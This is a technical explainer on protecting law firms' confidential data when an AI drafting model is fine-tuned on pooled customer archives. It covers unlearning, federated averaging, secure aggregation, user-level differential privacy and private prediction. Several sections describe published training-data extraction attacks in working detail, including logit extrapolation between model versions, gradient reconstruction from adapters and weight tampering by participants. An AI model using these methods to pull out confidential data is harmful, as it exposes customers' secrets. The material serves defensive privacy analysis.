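### When a customer withdraws

Suppose Firm A leaves and demands that the provider remove its data from the model. Yoon and colleagues argue that "unlearning" should mean producing a model that is indistinguishable, at least approximately, from one retrained without that data. If *D* is all the training data and *F* is Firm A's share, the standard is

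distance(unlearned model, model retrained on *D* without *F*) ≤ τ

for some small tolerance τ, where both sides stand for the range of models that random training could produce. This is a demanding standard, because it covers skills as well as text. If the tool learned a negotiating method only from Firm A, it should lose the method too.

| What the provider does | What it can prove | What can remain |
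|---|---|---|
| Deletes Firm A's adapter | The remaining weights never depended on Firm A's files, if the base model and the other adapters didn't use them | Backups, logs and saved drafts |
| Repeats the pooled fine-tuning without Firm A's files | The new weights never depended on those files | Old versions and saved outputs |
| Unlearns | The tests it ran did not bring the information out | The information itself, in the weights |

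The first two proofs require training records, because nobody can establish them from drafts alone. An outside auditor would need to see which files each model was trained on and which weights it started from.

To retrain without one firm's documents, the drafting company only has to return to the public base model and repeat its fine-tuning on the other 39 firms' documents. Researchers often dismiss retraining as too expensive, but they usually mean training a large model from scratch. The company could retrain on a fixed schedule and handle several withdrawals at once.

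The provider could also prepare for withdrawals by dividing the firms into groups and training separately on each, so that a withdrawal affects only one group. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes this approach, called SISA, as impractical to introduce once a model is trained and deployed. Smaller groups reduce the retraining needed after a withdrawal but pool less data, and with one firm per group the provider is back to separate adapters.

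Retraining protects Firm A only if the old model really disappears. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed how someone with token probabilities from both versions can exaggerate the difference between them:

log *q* = log *p*ₙₑw + *w*(log *p*ₒₗd − log *p*ₙₑw), with *w* > 1

The result, *q*, approximates the deleted text. Given the first half of each deleted passage in one collection, the old version of a small model, from before the deletion, completed 10.1% of the passages exactly. The retrained version completed 0.4%, and the two together completed 22.4%. With a larger model, combining the versions raised the rate less, from 38.4% for the old version alone to 43.8%. The provider should therefore shut down the old version as soon as the new one is ready, and never give customers token probabilities that they could save.

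Unlearning is the hardest option to defend to a departing customer. A provider would need to compare its model with a retrained one to show that it had met Yoon and colleagues' standard, and it could then serve the retrained model instead.

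## Federated training

Cleaning, unlearning and filtering all leave the 40 firms' documents on the provider's computers. In federated training, each firm keeps its documents, trains the model on its own machines and sends the provider only the resulting changes to the weights. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals have trained models on medical records this way, and banks have trained fraud detectors.

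A law firm could join a federated training scheme without uploading any client files. But every firm would still use the same model weights, trained partly on Firm A's settlement.

### One round of federated averaging

In the most common method, federated averaging, the provider's server sends the current weights *W* to the participants. Firm A trains its copy on its own archive, usually for many steps, and sends back the difference between its new weights and *W*. The other firms do the same. The server averages the differences and adds the result to the old weights:

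*W*′ = *W* + Σ *p*ₖ(*W*ₖ − *W*), where *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ / *n*

*W*ₖ is the weights participant *k* ended up with, *n*ₖ is the amount of data it holds, and *n* is the total, so firms with more data have more influence. The server then sends out *W*′ and the next round begins. If the firms train only an adapter, they exchange only the adapter's weights, which reduced traffic 130-fold in the experiments in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*.

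Averaging dilutes what any one firm contributes in a single round, but a confidential figure can still build up in the shared weights over many rounds. Suppose a weight is 0.500, and Firm A's training raises it to 0.580 because that makes "$3.8 million" more likely after the settlement clause. If all 40 firms have equal amounts of data and the other 39 don't change this weight, the average is 0.502. Firm A's training raises the weight again in the next round, and nothing lowers it if it matters only for text like Firm A's.

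### Updates and the finished model

Customer data can leak from a federated system in two ways. During training, anyone who sees a firm's update may be able to work out what text produced it. After training, the model may reproduce what it has memorized for anyone who uses it, even if the updates were hidden.

Federated training can even make the second kind worse. Firm C would see only the model's outputs as an ordinary customer, but as a participant it receives the weights. It can then read every token's probability, run as many queries as its computers allow and compare each round's model with the one before.

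### Rebuilding text from an update

For a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, the gradient in one training step is

Σ *δ*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

where *x*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token *i* of the training text, and *δ*ᵢ is the slope of the penalty with respect to the layer's output for that token. The gradient is therefore a mixture of the tokens' own vectors. In the first layer, the server knows the vector for every token in the vocabulary, so it can check which of them could be part of the mixture.

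Early attacks, mostly on images, started with a guess at the training data and adjusted it until its gradient matched the real one. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, instead identify the tokens first and then assemble them into sentences, using the gradients of a second adapter and the rules of ordinary language to discard wrong combinations. The server in their attack follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. On GPT-2, BERT and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, they rebuilt batches of up to 128 short texts with scores above 99 out of 100 for matching words and word pairs, at least 90 points higher than earlier methods achieved on large batches.

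Adapters can leak training data, although many people had assumed they would be safer because participants send the server much less information. Chen and colleagues' attack requires a small trained module directly after the layer that turns tokens into vectors, and they say it would not directly apply to other methods such as LoRA. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes an attack that does work on LoRA, but it requires a dishonest server. The server sends out an altered base model and altered adapter weights that make the participants' gradients contain their training data in recoverable form. Firm A could avoid the altered base model by downloading the original from its developer, but the adapter's starting weights would still come from the server.

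Both attacks work on gradients. In federated averaging, Firm A would send only the total change to its model weights after many training steps through its whole archive, which combines far more text than a batch of 128 short sentences. A server would probably recover much less text, though little more than one unusual clause might be enough to leak confidential information.

### Hiding each update in a sum

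Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any of them separately. In one version, the participants agree on random masks that add up to zero. Suppose three firms' updates would change a weight by 8, 1 and −3, and their masks are 50, −70 and 20. The server receives 58, −69 and 17. It can't work out any firm's update from these numbers, but their sum is 6, the same as without the masks. Real systems draw the masks from a much larger range.

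If a participant disconnects partway through, its mask no longer cancels out. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, say that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that the need to keep phones online through several exchanges has limited its use. They describe a new protocol in which each phone submits its data in a single message. Google is using it to collect statistics on its safety features, not to train language models. Disconnections should be less of a problem for 40 firms with their own servers. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* reports that an encrypted form of aggregation added negligible computation.

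The protection depends on who the other participants are. If the provider controlled 39 of the 40 participants, it could subtract their updates from the total and recover Firm A's update. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) lists fake participants among the weaknesses of cryptographic aggregation. By checking the membership list, law firms can guard against this better than phone owners can.

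Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to catch, because the provider can inspect neither Firm C's documents nor its separate update.

### A participant who follows the rules

Firm C might take part honestly and just query the shared model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, tested this with five participants who trained LoRA adapters on Chinese legal documents. The attacker took the 50 tokens before each personal detail in its own documents and had the shared model continue each passage 15 times. Legal documents resemble each other, so text that precedes a personal detail in one participant's documents may also precede one in another's.

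The attack on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights recovered 30.7% of the 8,870 personal details that only the victim held. With an older Qwen model, the rate was 22.9%, but a much larger set of prompts raised it to 56.2%. Fine-tuning the model further on the attacker's own data then raised the rate to 56.6%, the study's headline result.

Most of this did not come from the federated training. With the larger set of prompts, the fine-tuned model produced 5,165 of the victim's details in one comparison, but the base model produced 4,919. With the smaller set, Baichuan 2 produced 2,568 after fine-tuning and 2,566 before. Masking the personal details before training only reduced the number recovered from the older Qwen model from 2,034 to 2,017. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the public documents may have been in the base models' training data. Some matches were probably guesses, since the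 smaller set of prompts produced over a million continuations, and the details most often recovered were names, addresses and birthdays.

Hu and colleagues count the 407 details that only the fine-tuned Baichuan model produced as evidence of memorization. But the base model alone produced 405 others, so random variation between runs could explain both numbers. Hu and colleagues also report rates of 23.0% and 26.4% for two models that they say had not trained on Chinese legal documents. Without the same comparison with the base models, those rates don't show that fine-tuning was responsible.

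### A participant who alters the weights

*Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, 2026) describes a more aggressive participant. In the main setup, 100 participants train a model to complete text, and the server picks 20 of them at random for each of 700 rounds. The attacker is one of the 100 and never sees anyone's gradients. It knows the standard wording that comes before a secret, such as "Your verification code is", but not the secret itself. In a stronger version of the attack, the server reveals to the attacker which rounds the victims took part in and passes on their individual updates.

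The attack relies on two findings. First, the shared model is most likely to reveal a victim's data just after a round in which the victim took part, and later rounds partly erase the effect. An attacker who saves versions of the model during training can therefore recover more data than an attacker who has only the final version. Second, training on unusual strings, such as phone numbers, changes certain layers much more than training on ordinary English. Exaggerating those changes makes the model more likely to reproduce such strings and hardly affects its ordinary writing.

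The attacker can make these alterations privately on saved copies, and can also send altered weights to the server so that they enter the shared model. Rashid and colleagues planted 200 made-up secrets in Wikipedia text, with up to 50 copies of each, and counted a secret as recovered if it was among the model's three best completions. The table shows how many they recovered.

| Attack | GPT-2 | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion weights |
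|---|---|---|---|
| Alters saved copies only | 111 | 88 | 125 |
| Also sends altered weights to the server | 124 | 95 | 137 |
| Also gets help from the server | 139 | 110 | 142 |

On real Enron emails, the strongest version recovered 80 of 125 sensitive passages from Gemma.

Sending altered weights exposed only 7 to 13 more secrets in these tests. Most of the leakage came from the model copies that every participant receives during normal training, so it would continue even if the provider rejected every tampered update.

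Encrypting the updates barely helped. In a test with GPT-2 and the Enron emails, the attacker recovered 67 passages without any defense and 64 with encrypted aggregation, because it still received the shared model. Scrubbing the emails beforehand reduced the number to 41, even though the scrubbing program caught the sensitive text in only about 47% of the passages. Also weakening the neurons most closely linked to private text reduced it to 29.

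A small group of companies could be more exposed than these participants were. Rashid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dishonest server makes the victims take part in every round, and 164 of the 200 secrets were recovered from the final GPT-2 model. In a group of 40 firms, taking part in every round would be normal, but each firm's update would also be diluted by 39 others, about twice as many as in the experiment.

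### Whether averaging reduces memorization

The belief that federated training reduces memorization goes back to work at Google on phone keyboards. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) trained a model with only 1.3 million weights on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. They planted 90 canaries of five random words each and counted how many the model completed when given the first word. To find out what affected memorization, they varied the training method and whether each user's posts stayed together.

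| Arrangement of the posts | Ordinary training | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled together | 42–45 | 56–58 |
| Grouped by user | 19–39 | 0–2 |

Averaging by itself increased memorization. It reduced memorization only when each user's posts stayed together, as they do in a real federated system. This is probably because shuffling spreads the copies of a canary across many simulated users, so more of them train the model on it in each round. When the copies stay with a few real users, most participants in a round have no copy of the canary.

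Even then, the fully federated models ranked 19 to 26 of the canaries above two million random alternatives, compared with 52 to 54 for ordinary training on shuffled posts.

Recent studies of larger models find a weaker effect. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, three participants each trained on a different collection of medical questions, with real hospital records mixed in. Federated models generally memorized fewer of the records than pooled ones did. But full fine-tuning still produced what the paper calls "alarmingly high rates of memorization", and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights memorized slightly more in federated training than in pooled training. The researchers suggest this was because each participant had its own learning rate, suited to its own data.

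Using LoRA reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten in the federated models, but the amount memorized depends heavily on the adapter's size. In pooled training with records that appeared ten times, a Llama model with 3 billion weights exactly completed 0.3% of those records when the adapter's inner dimension was 16, 21% when it was 64 and 49% when it was 256. Accuracy on medical questions was about 51% for the first two sizes and 54% for the third, so a provider would gain little from the larger adapters.

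Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, looked for memorization of ordinary training text instead of planted secrets. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights for three participants and, like Zeng and colleagues, used plagiarism software to count the prompts that made the model produce training text. The last two columns of the table give separate results for prompts that produced text from the same participant's data and prompts that produced text from another participant's data.

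| Task | Pooled | Federated | Same participant's text | Another participant's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.56% | 0.43% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Dialogue | 3.42% | 3.99% | 1.53% | 1.45% |
| Question answering | 2.15% | 2.92% | 1.45% | 0.81% |
| Classification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Federated training reduced memorization in one task and increased it in two. The last column comes closest to measuring cross-customer leakage, since it covers cases where one firm's text prompts the model to output another firm's. But some of the matches are probably stock phrases, particularly in dialogue, where the last two columns are almost equal. Switching to a variant of the averaging method called FedProx raised the last-column figure for question answering from 0.81% to 2.15%.

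Udsa and colleagues attribute the difference from Google's result to the kind of text, since canaries are unlike anything else in the data. Firm A's settlement figure is closer to a canary than to a typical sentence, because no other firm's documents help to predict it. That would favor Google's more hopeful result, but the number of participants counts against applying it here.

### Forty firms and millions of phones

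In Thakkar and colleagues' largest test, each round averaged updates from 5,000 users, each with about 2,000 words. One user had 0.02% of the influence in a round and took part in only some rounds. In a group of 40 equal firms, Firm A would have 2.5% of the influence, 125 times as much, and would take part in every round. Averaging would therefore protect Firm A's data far less than it protected Google's canaries.

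Firm A's contribution would also be easier to recognize than a phone user's, because law firms differ more in style and subject. If Firm A is the only member that handles marine salvage, a sudden improvement in the model's salvage clauses must come from Firm A's files. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this inference, even though it hides who sent which update. Hiding a participant by adding random noise would also reduce the model's accuracy more, since the noise has to cover a firm's 2.5% share of the average instead of a phone user's 0.02%.

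Unlike phones, companies can sign contracts, find out who else is taking part and audit the software they run. These measures help against a dishonest provider or a member caught tampering, but not against a member that quietly queries its own copy of the model.

### Google's keyboard

*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) lists Google, Apple and Meta among the companies that use federated systems in production. One of the best documented examples is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, which uses federated training for features such as next-word prediction. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google added secure aggregation and differential privacy to the basic method. By February 2024, all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction had a formal privacy guarantee, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device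 language models* (2024).

Users still had to trust the server. A phone's owner could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on the phone, but could not verify what Google's computers did with the updates. Daly and colleagues describe a new system, now in use for Gboard, that addresses this with trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a server's processor and memory that let outsiders verify which program is running inside them.

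In the new system, the phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them with a policy that lists the exact programs allowed to process them. A key service, which also runs in isolated hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the policies and the programs in a public log, and the phone checks for them there before it uploads anything. The approved program then trains the model on the server, adds the noise that differential privacy requires and releases the result.

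Raw data now leaves the phone, though only in encrypted form, which reverses the original idea of federated training. Google has redefined the term to mean that participants control which programs may use their data, wherever the computation happens. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard's models now train faster and are more accurate, with stronger privacy guarantees. One reason is that the server collects all the uploads before training starts, so it can space out each phone's contributions evenly instead of waiting for phones to become available.

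The hardware is the weak point. Gascón and Raykova note that researchers regularly find ways to extract information from its isolated areas, and expect them to find more. Their system therefore adds encryption that keeps individual data hidden even if the isolation fails. But this encryption only allows numbers to be added up, so it couldn't protect the documents in a system like Gboard's, which has to decrypt the training examples to train on them.

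A group of law firms could use the same design. If the program released only the finished model, Firm C could not save intermediate versions or send in altered weights, though it could still upload fake agreements. The provider could not read Firm A's files unless the hardware's isolation failed. But the noise is the only part of Google's design that limits what the finished model can reveal.

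## Differential privacy with the customer as the unit

Google adds enough noise when training its keyboard models to meet a differential privacy guarantee, which protects one unit of data at a time. For the drafting tool, the natural unit is everything one law firm has uploaded.

### What the guarantee limits

Suppose the provider trained its model twice, once with Firm A's files and once without. Because the training includes random noise, each version could produce many different models, some more likely than others. Differential privacy requires the two sets of probabilities to be close. In the definition used by Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a training process *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one unit and any set *S* of possible results,

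Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

When δ is zero, whatever Firm C observes is at most e^ε times as likely if Firm A's files were in the training data as if they weren't. If Firm C initially thought the two cases equally likely, its odds that the files were included can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The inequality also limits how often the settlement figure appears. In the earlier example, a model never trained on Firm A's agreement wrote "$3.8 million" about once in 300 attempts. A model trained on the agreement could write the figure at most e^ε times as often, averaged over the noise in training.

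| ε | Greatest certainty that Firm A's files were used | Greatest chance that a draft contains the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 49% |
| 8 | 99.97% | No limit |

The δ term allows for rare failures and has to be very small. A program that published each firm's whole archive with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 40 firms and δ = 1/40, it would publish one archive on average. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of individuals.

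Once training has met the definition, nothing anyone does with the model can weaken the guarantee. Firm C could request a million drafts, read every probability or download the weights, and the limits in the table would still hold. But the privacy losses from separate uses of the same data add up. If the provider retrained the model on Firm A's files every month at ε = 1 and released each version, the simple total after a year would be ε = 12.

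### Training with clipped and noisy updates

The usual way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent). At each step, the program picks a random batch of records, giving every record the same small chance of selection. It then computes a separate gradient *g* for each record in the batch, and shortens any that are too long:

clip(*g*) = *g* × min(1, *C* / ‖*g*‖)

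Here ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and *C* is the limit. If *C* is 1, the program multiplies a gradient of length 5 by 0.2 and leaves one of length 0.6 unchanged. Surprising text, such as a settlement figure, tends to produce long gradients, so clipping often affects such text most.

The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every entry and divides by the batch size *B*:

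*g̃* = (1/*B*) × [Σ clip(*g*ᵢ) + noise with standard deviation σ*C*]

It then adjusts the weights by this noisy average, where ordinary training would use the exact one. No single record can change the sum by more than *C*, and the noise is meant to hide a change of that size. An accounting program calculates ε for the whole run from the number of steps, the share of records in each batch, and σ. In practice, the provider chooses ε first and has the program find the required σ.

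This method limits leakage of any secret in a customer's data, whether it is a figure such as "$3.8 million", a planned merger or an unfiled patent. Unlike scrubbing or preference training, it doesn't require anyone to recognize the secret first.

The noise is essential. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested clipping with and without it in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, repeating each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned LoRA adapters. With ordinary training, a Llama model completed 94.7% of the details that had appeared 20 times. Clipping alone reduced this to 38.7%, but the model still completed every detail that had appeared 50 times. For one of the Gemma models, clipping raised the share of details completed at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.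 With noise added to reach ε = 5, none of the four models completed any of the planted details.

### One record or one customer

The definition of differential privacy applies to datasets that differ in one unit, and most research on language models has used a single training record as that unit. This protects a customer who contributes one record much better than one who contributes thousands.

Suppose the provider guarantees ε = 0.5 for each document, and Firm A has uploaded 2,000. Removing the first document changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Removing the second can change it by the same factor again. For *k* documents, the simple group bound is

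ε for the firm = *k* × ε for one document

which gives 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 and protects nothing. The 16 copies of the settlement agreement alone bring the bound to 8, or 99.97% certainty. To promise ε = 1 for the whole firm by this method, the provider would need ε = 0.0005 for each document. The bound on δ also grows with *k*, and much faster than *k* itself.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact bound for DP-SGD. If δ stays fixed, the general-purpose bound on ε can grow exponentially with the number of records per user, whereas the exact bound grew almost in proportion to that number in the paper's examples, which had up to ten records per user. But proportional growth still leaves a firm with 2,000 documents almost unprotected unless the provider uses only a few of them.

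Kandpal and colleagues also demonstrated this weakness with an attack that recognizes contributors by their writing. The attack still identified many Enron employees when differential privacy was applied to individual emails.

### Sampling and clipping whole customers

The provider can protect a firm directly by treating all of that firm's documents as one unit during training. At each step, the program picks some firms at random, takes a few documents from each and averages their gradients into one gradient per firm. It clips each firm's gradient to a norm of at most *C*, sums the clipped gradients and adds noise to the sum. Firm A's influence on a step is then at most *C*, whether it has uploaded three documents or 30,000. This resembles federated averaging, except that the documents are on the provider's servers.

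Alternatively, the provider can cap the number of documents per firm and run ordinary DP-SGD on what remains, with enough extra noise to protect all of a firm's remaining documents together. This needs fewer changes to existing software. Charles and colleagues found that the median number of records per user worked well as the cap.

They compared the two methods on a model with 350 million weights, using posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users and articles from 8,759 news sites. Sampling whole users usually worked better, particularly with a large computing budget. With either method, the fine-tuned model did better than the original in every setting. Two members of the team, Ganesh and Charles (2025), describe this in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* as evidence that private fine-tuning is practical.

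The protection that Charles and colleagues report for the news sites is hypothetical, however. They considered 8,759 contributors so few that they calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many.

Chua and colleagues also sampled whole users when fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with LoRA adapters. One dataset held emails from about 18,000 Enron senders, with a median of two per sender. The other held summaries of about 184 books, and each book was a unit. The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

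| Training | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 35.08 | 27.43 |
| ε = 1 | 33.36 | 27.29 |
| ε = 3 | 30.98 | 27.15 |
| ε = 8 | 28.32 | 27.02 |
| No noise | 18.64 | 24.12 |

On the emails, the models improved steadily as ε rose, but even at ε = 8 they performed much worse than the model trained without noise. On the summaries, a sixteenfold increase in ε made almost no difference. The private models probably learned little at any of these settings because there were so few books.

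### Why 40 firms are too few

A short calculation shows why the number of contributors matters so much. Suppose each of *n* firms supplies one clipped update of length at most *C*, and the provider adds noise once. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a standard formula gives

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε ≈ 4.8

After averaging, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 4.8*C*/*n*. Across *d* weights, it adds up to a length of about

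4.8 × *C* × √*d* / *n*

The average of the firms' updates can't be longer than *C*, and it reaches that length only if all the updates point in the same direction. For the adapter described earlier, which applies to one table of weights, *d* is 65,536 and √*d* is 256.

| Contributors | Length of the noise, relative to the longest possible signal |
|---|---|
| 40 law firms | 31 |
| 184 books | 6.7 |
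| 8,759 news sites | 0.14 |
| 342,477 Stack Overflow users | 0.004 |
| 1 million phone users | 0.001 |

An exact calculation lowers these figures by about a quarter. Even at ε = 8, the noise for 40 firms would be nearly four times as long as the signal. A real adapter also covers many tables.

Training in more steps doesn't help, because each firm takes part more often and the noise in each step has to grow to compensate. Sampling fewer firms per step reduces the noise needed, but leaves fewer firms to average it over. The length of the noise overstates the damage, since some of the noise changes weights in ways that hardly affect the output. The provider could also train far fewer parameters, but to make the noise no longer than the signal at ε = 1, it could train only about 68, which is very few for learning to draft contracts.

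A more refined algorithm adds less noise when contributors' updates nearly agree. Chua and colleagues calculated that it would beat the simpler method only if the distance between updates were within about a tenth of the clipping limit. In their data, the distances were about as large as the limit. Updates from law firms with different specialties seem unlikely to be closer together.

The guarantee also causes a loss that no better algorithm can avoid. The archive's only salvage agreement comes from one firm, so the guarantee suppresses anything useful the model could learn from it, along with the settlement figure.

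### Accuracy, compute and VaultGemma

More computing power can make up for only part of the loss. McKenna, Huang and colleagues at Google trained models with up to 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise and with none, and used the results to predict the best use of a given computing budget (*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, 2025). The best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one for the same computing budget, and it needed much larger batches. Choosing the settings well reduced the compute needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with their baseline settings.

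But beyond a certain point, extra compute hardly improved the model unless ε or the amount of data also increased. When people contribute several records each, McKenna and colleagues measure the amount of data by the number of people. Counting firms the same way, the drafting company has a dataset of size 40, however many documents the firms upload. The experiments covered training from scratch, so the exact figures may not carry over to fine-tuning.

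Google used these findings to build VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. An average batch held 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or about 530 million tokens. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in nine billion. The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of an ordinary Gemma model of similar size and a version of GPT-2 from 2019.

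| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) estimates that the private model performs comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google's team also prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some.

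VaultGemma's privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may be part of a long document or several short ones packed together. Google could sample the same document up to seven times, and counted repeated sequences as separate units. Under the simple group bound, ε rises from 2 for one sequence to 14 for seven copies of it. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model's answers essentially don't reflect a fact found in only one sequence, but that it can generally supply a fact found in many. They recommend protecting whole users where it is clear whose data is whose, as it usually is for law firms' uploads.

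A provider that used VaultGemma as its base model would still have to protect its customers' documents during fine-tuning. VaultGemma was one of Noor and colleagues' four models, and after ordinary fine-tuning it completed 45.8% of the planted details that had appeared 50 times.

Private training can also make a model produce more false statements, which is a serious problem for a legal tool. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, used it to write articles on the same topics, and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. On AI topics too recent for the base model to know, ordinary fine-tuning raised this share from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, which is no better than the base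 model. Here too, the guarantee covered only short stretches of text, so protecting whole contributors would require more noise.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or below, even 60 weren't enough. A drafting tool trained this way might fail to learn a standard notice period that appears in hundreds of agreements, and give a plausible but wrong one instead.

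### Private votes instead of private weights

The provider could leave its training unchanged and add the noise when the model generates text, which is called private prediction. This suits a provider that already has a separate adapter for each firm, because the adapters can vote on each token.

After "in full and final", nearly all 40 adapters would vote for "settlement". After "shall pay $", Firm A's adapter might vote for "3" while the others split among many tokens. PATE, the best-known method of this kind, adds noise to the vote counts and releases only the winner. Removing Firm A changes one count by one vote, so noise of several votes hides its effect. Adding noise to vote counts instead of thousands of weights is an advantage for a small group.

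But every released token uses some of the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 per token, the simplest version adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 votes, which is large when only 40 votes are cast. Adding up the per-token values gives ε = 50 for a 500-token draft. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with use.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) describes how later versions of PATE reduce the privacy loss. In these versions, an answer adds less privacy loss when the voters clearly agree, and no answer is given when there is no clear winner. PATE also limits the loss by having the voters answer only a limited number of public examples and training a new "student" model on those answers. The student can then answer any number of requests without further privacy loss. However, PATE was designed to sort examples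 into categories, while writing a contract requires hundreds of choices among tens of thousands of tokens.

SubMix adapts the idea to language models, as Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *Submix*, explain. They divide the users into groups, split each group in half and fine-tune a model on each half. If the two halves predict the same next token, it probably doesn't depend on one user's secret, and the system relies on their prediction. If they disagree, it leans toward a public model:

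*p* = λ × *p*(average of the two halves) + (1 − λ) × *p*(public model)

Here λ falls toward zero as the disagreement grows. When the budget runs out, the system has to stop or use only the public model.

On GPT-2, SubMix kept nearly 75% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning at ε = 2 over 1,024 next-token predictions, enough for about two 500-token drafts. Its guarantee is a relaxed form of differential privacy, and its ε isn't directly comparable with the others in this section.

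A successor, PMixED, gives a standard guarantee and fixes the number of tokens in advance. The more tokens the provider plans to release, the closer each prediction must stay to the public model's. In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's tests, PMixED kept at most 56% of the benefit of private data for short runs and 1% to 3% after a million tokens. If each of the 39 other firms drafted ten 500-token settlements a week, together they would use a million tokens in about five weeks.

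Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own method kept 98% of the benefit throughout by replacing differential privacy with a different guarantee. They build 128 overlapping training sets, with each record in exactly half of them, and secretly choose one as the real set. Models trained on the different sets vote on each token, and the system adds noise only where they disagree. In their main tests, someone who had seen a million tokens could correctly guess whether a given record was in the real set at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

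However, when the researchers forced models to memorize a canary, the system still wrote it out, about equally often whether or not the canary was in the real set. Firm C could read "$3.8 million" in a draft and be unable to tell which training set it came from, but Firm A's figure would still be exposed.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even correct training with a small ε doesn't protect a fact that several customers hold. If the lawyers on both sides of the settlement use the tool, the other firm's files still contain the settlement figure after Firm A's are removed. The simple bound on the effect of removing both firms' files is 2ε. This bound weakens with each additional firm that holds the fact, so differential privacy does little to hide what insurers usually pay. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the base model learned before private training began.

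The provider may also be wrong about who owns a record. A law firm with offices in five cities might have five accounts, and if the software treats each account as a customer, the firm's real bound is five times the stated one. A client that has used six law firms has its secrets in six units. In Chua and colleagues' Enron experiment, the unit was the sender, so an employee's secrets were protected only in messages that employee had sent. If a colleague quoted them in a reply, they also became part of the colleague's unit.

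Software errors can invalidate the guarantee without noticeably changing the model's behavior. The accounting usually assumes that the program picks each batch independently at random, but many programs shuffle the data once and work through it in order. Charles and colleagues did this themselves, and warn against reporting guarantees for sensitive data on that basis, since shuffling can give weaker protection than calculated. VaultGemma's developers switched to random selection for this reason. Developers also commonly choose settings such as the clipping limit by repeated trials on the private data, but the usual accounting doesn't include those trials.

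A simpler error would be to clip each document but claim protection for each customer. *Private PoEtry* (2026) describes using the same unit for clipping and protection as common practice. It also shows that a program can clip several protected units together and keep the guarantee. Clipping only parts of a unit, however, requires extra noise to cover all the parts a customer contributes.

### Whether a large ε is good enough

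At ε = 8, the formal limit on Firm C's certainty is 99.97%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Many researchers still use values of ε this high because attacks tend to fall far short of that limit.

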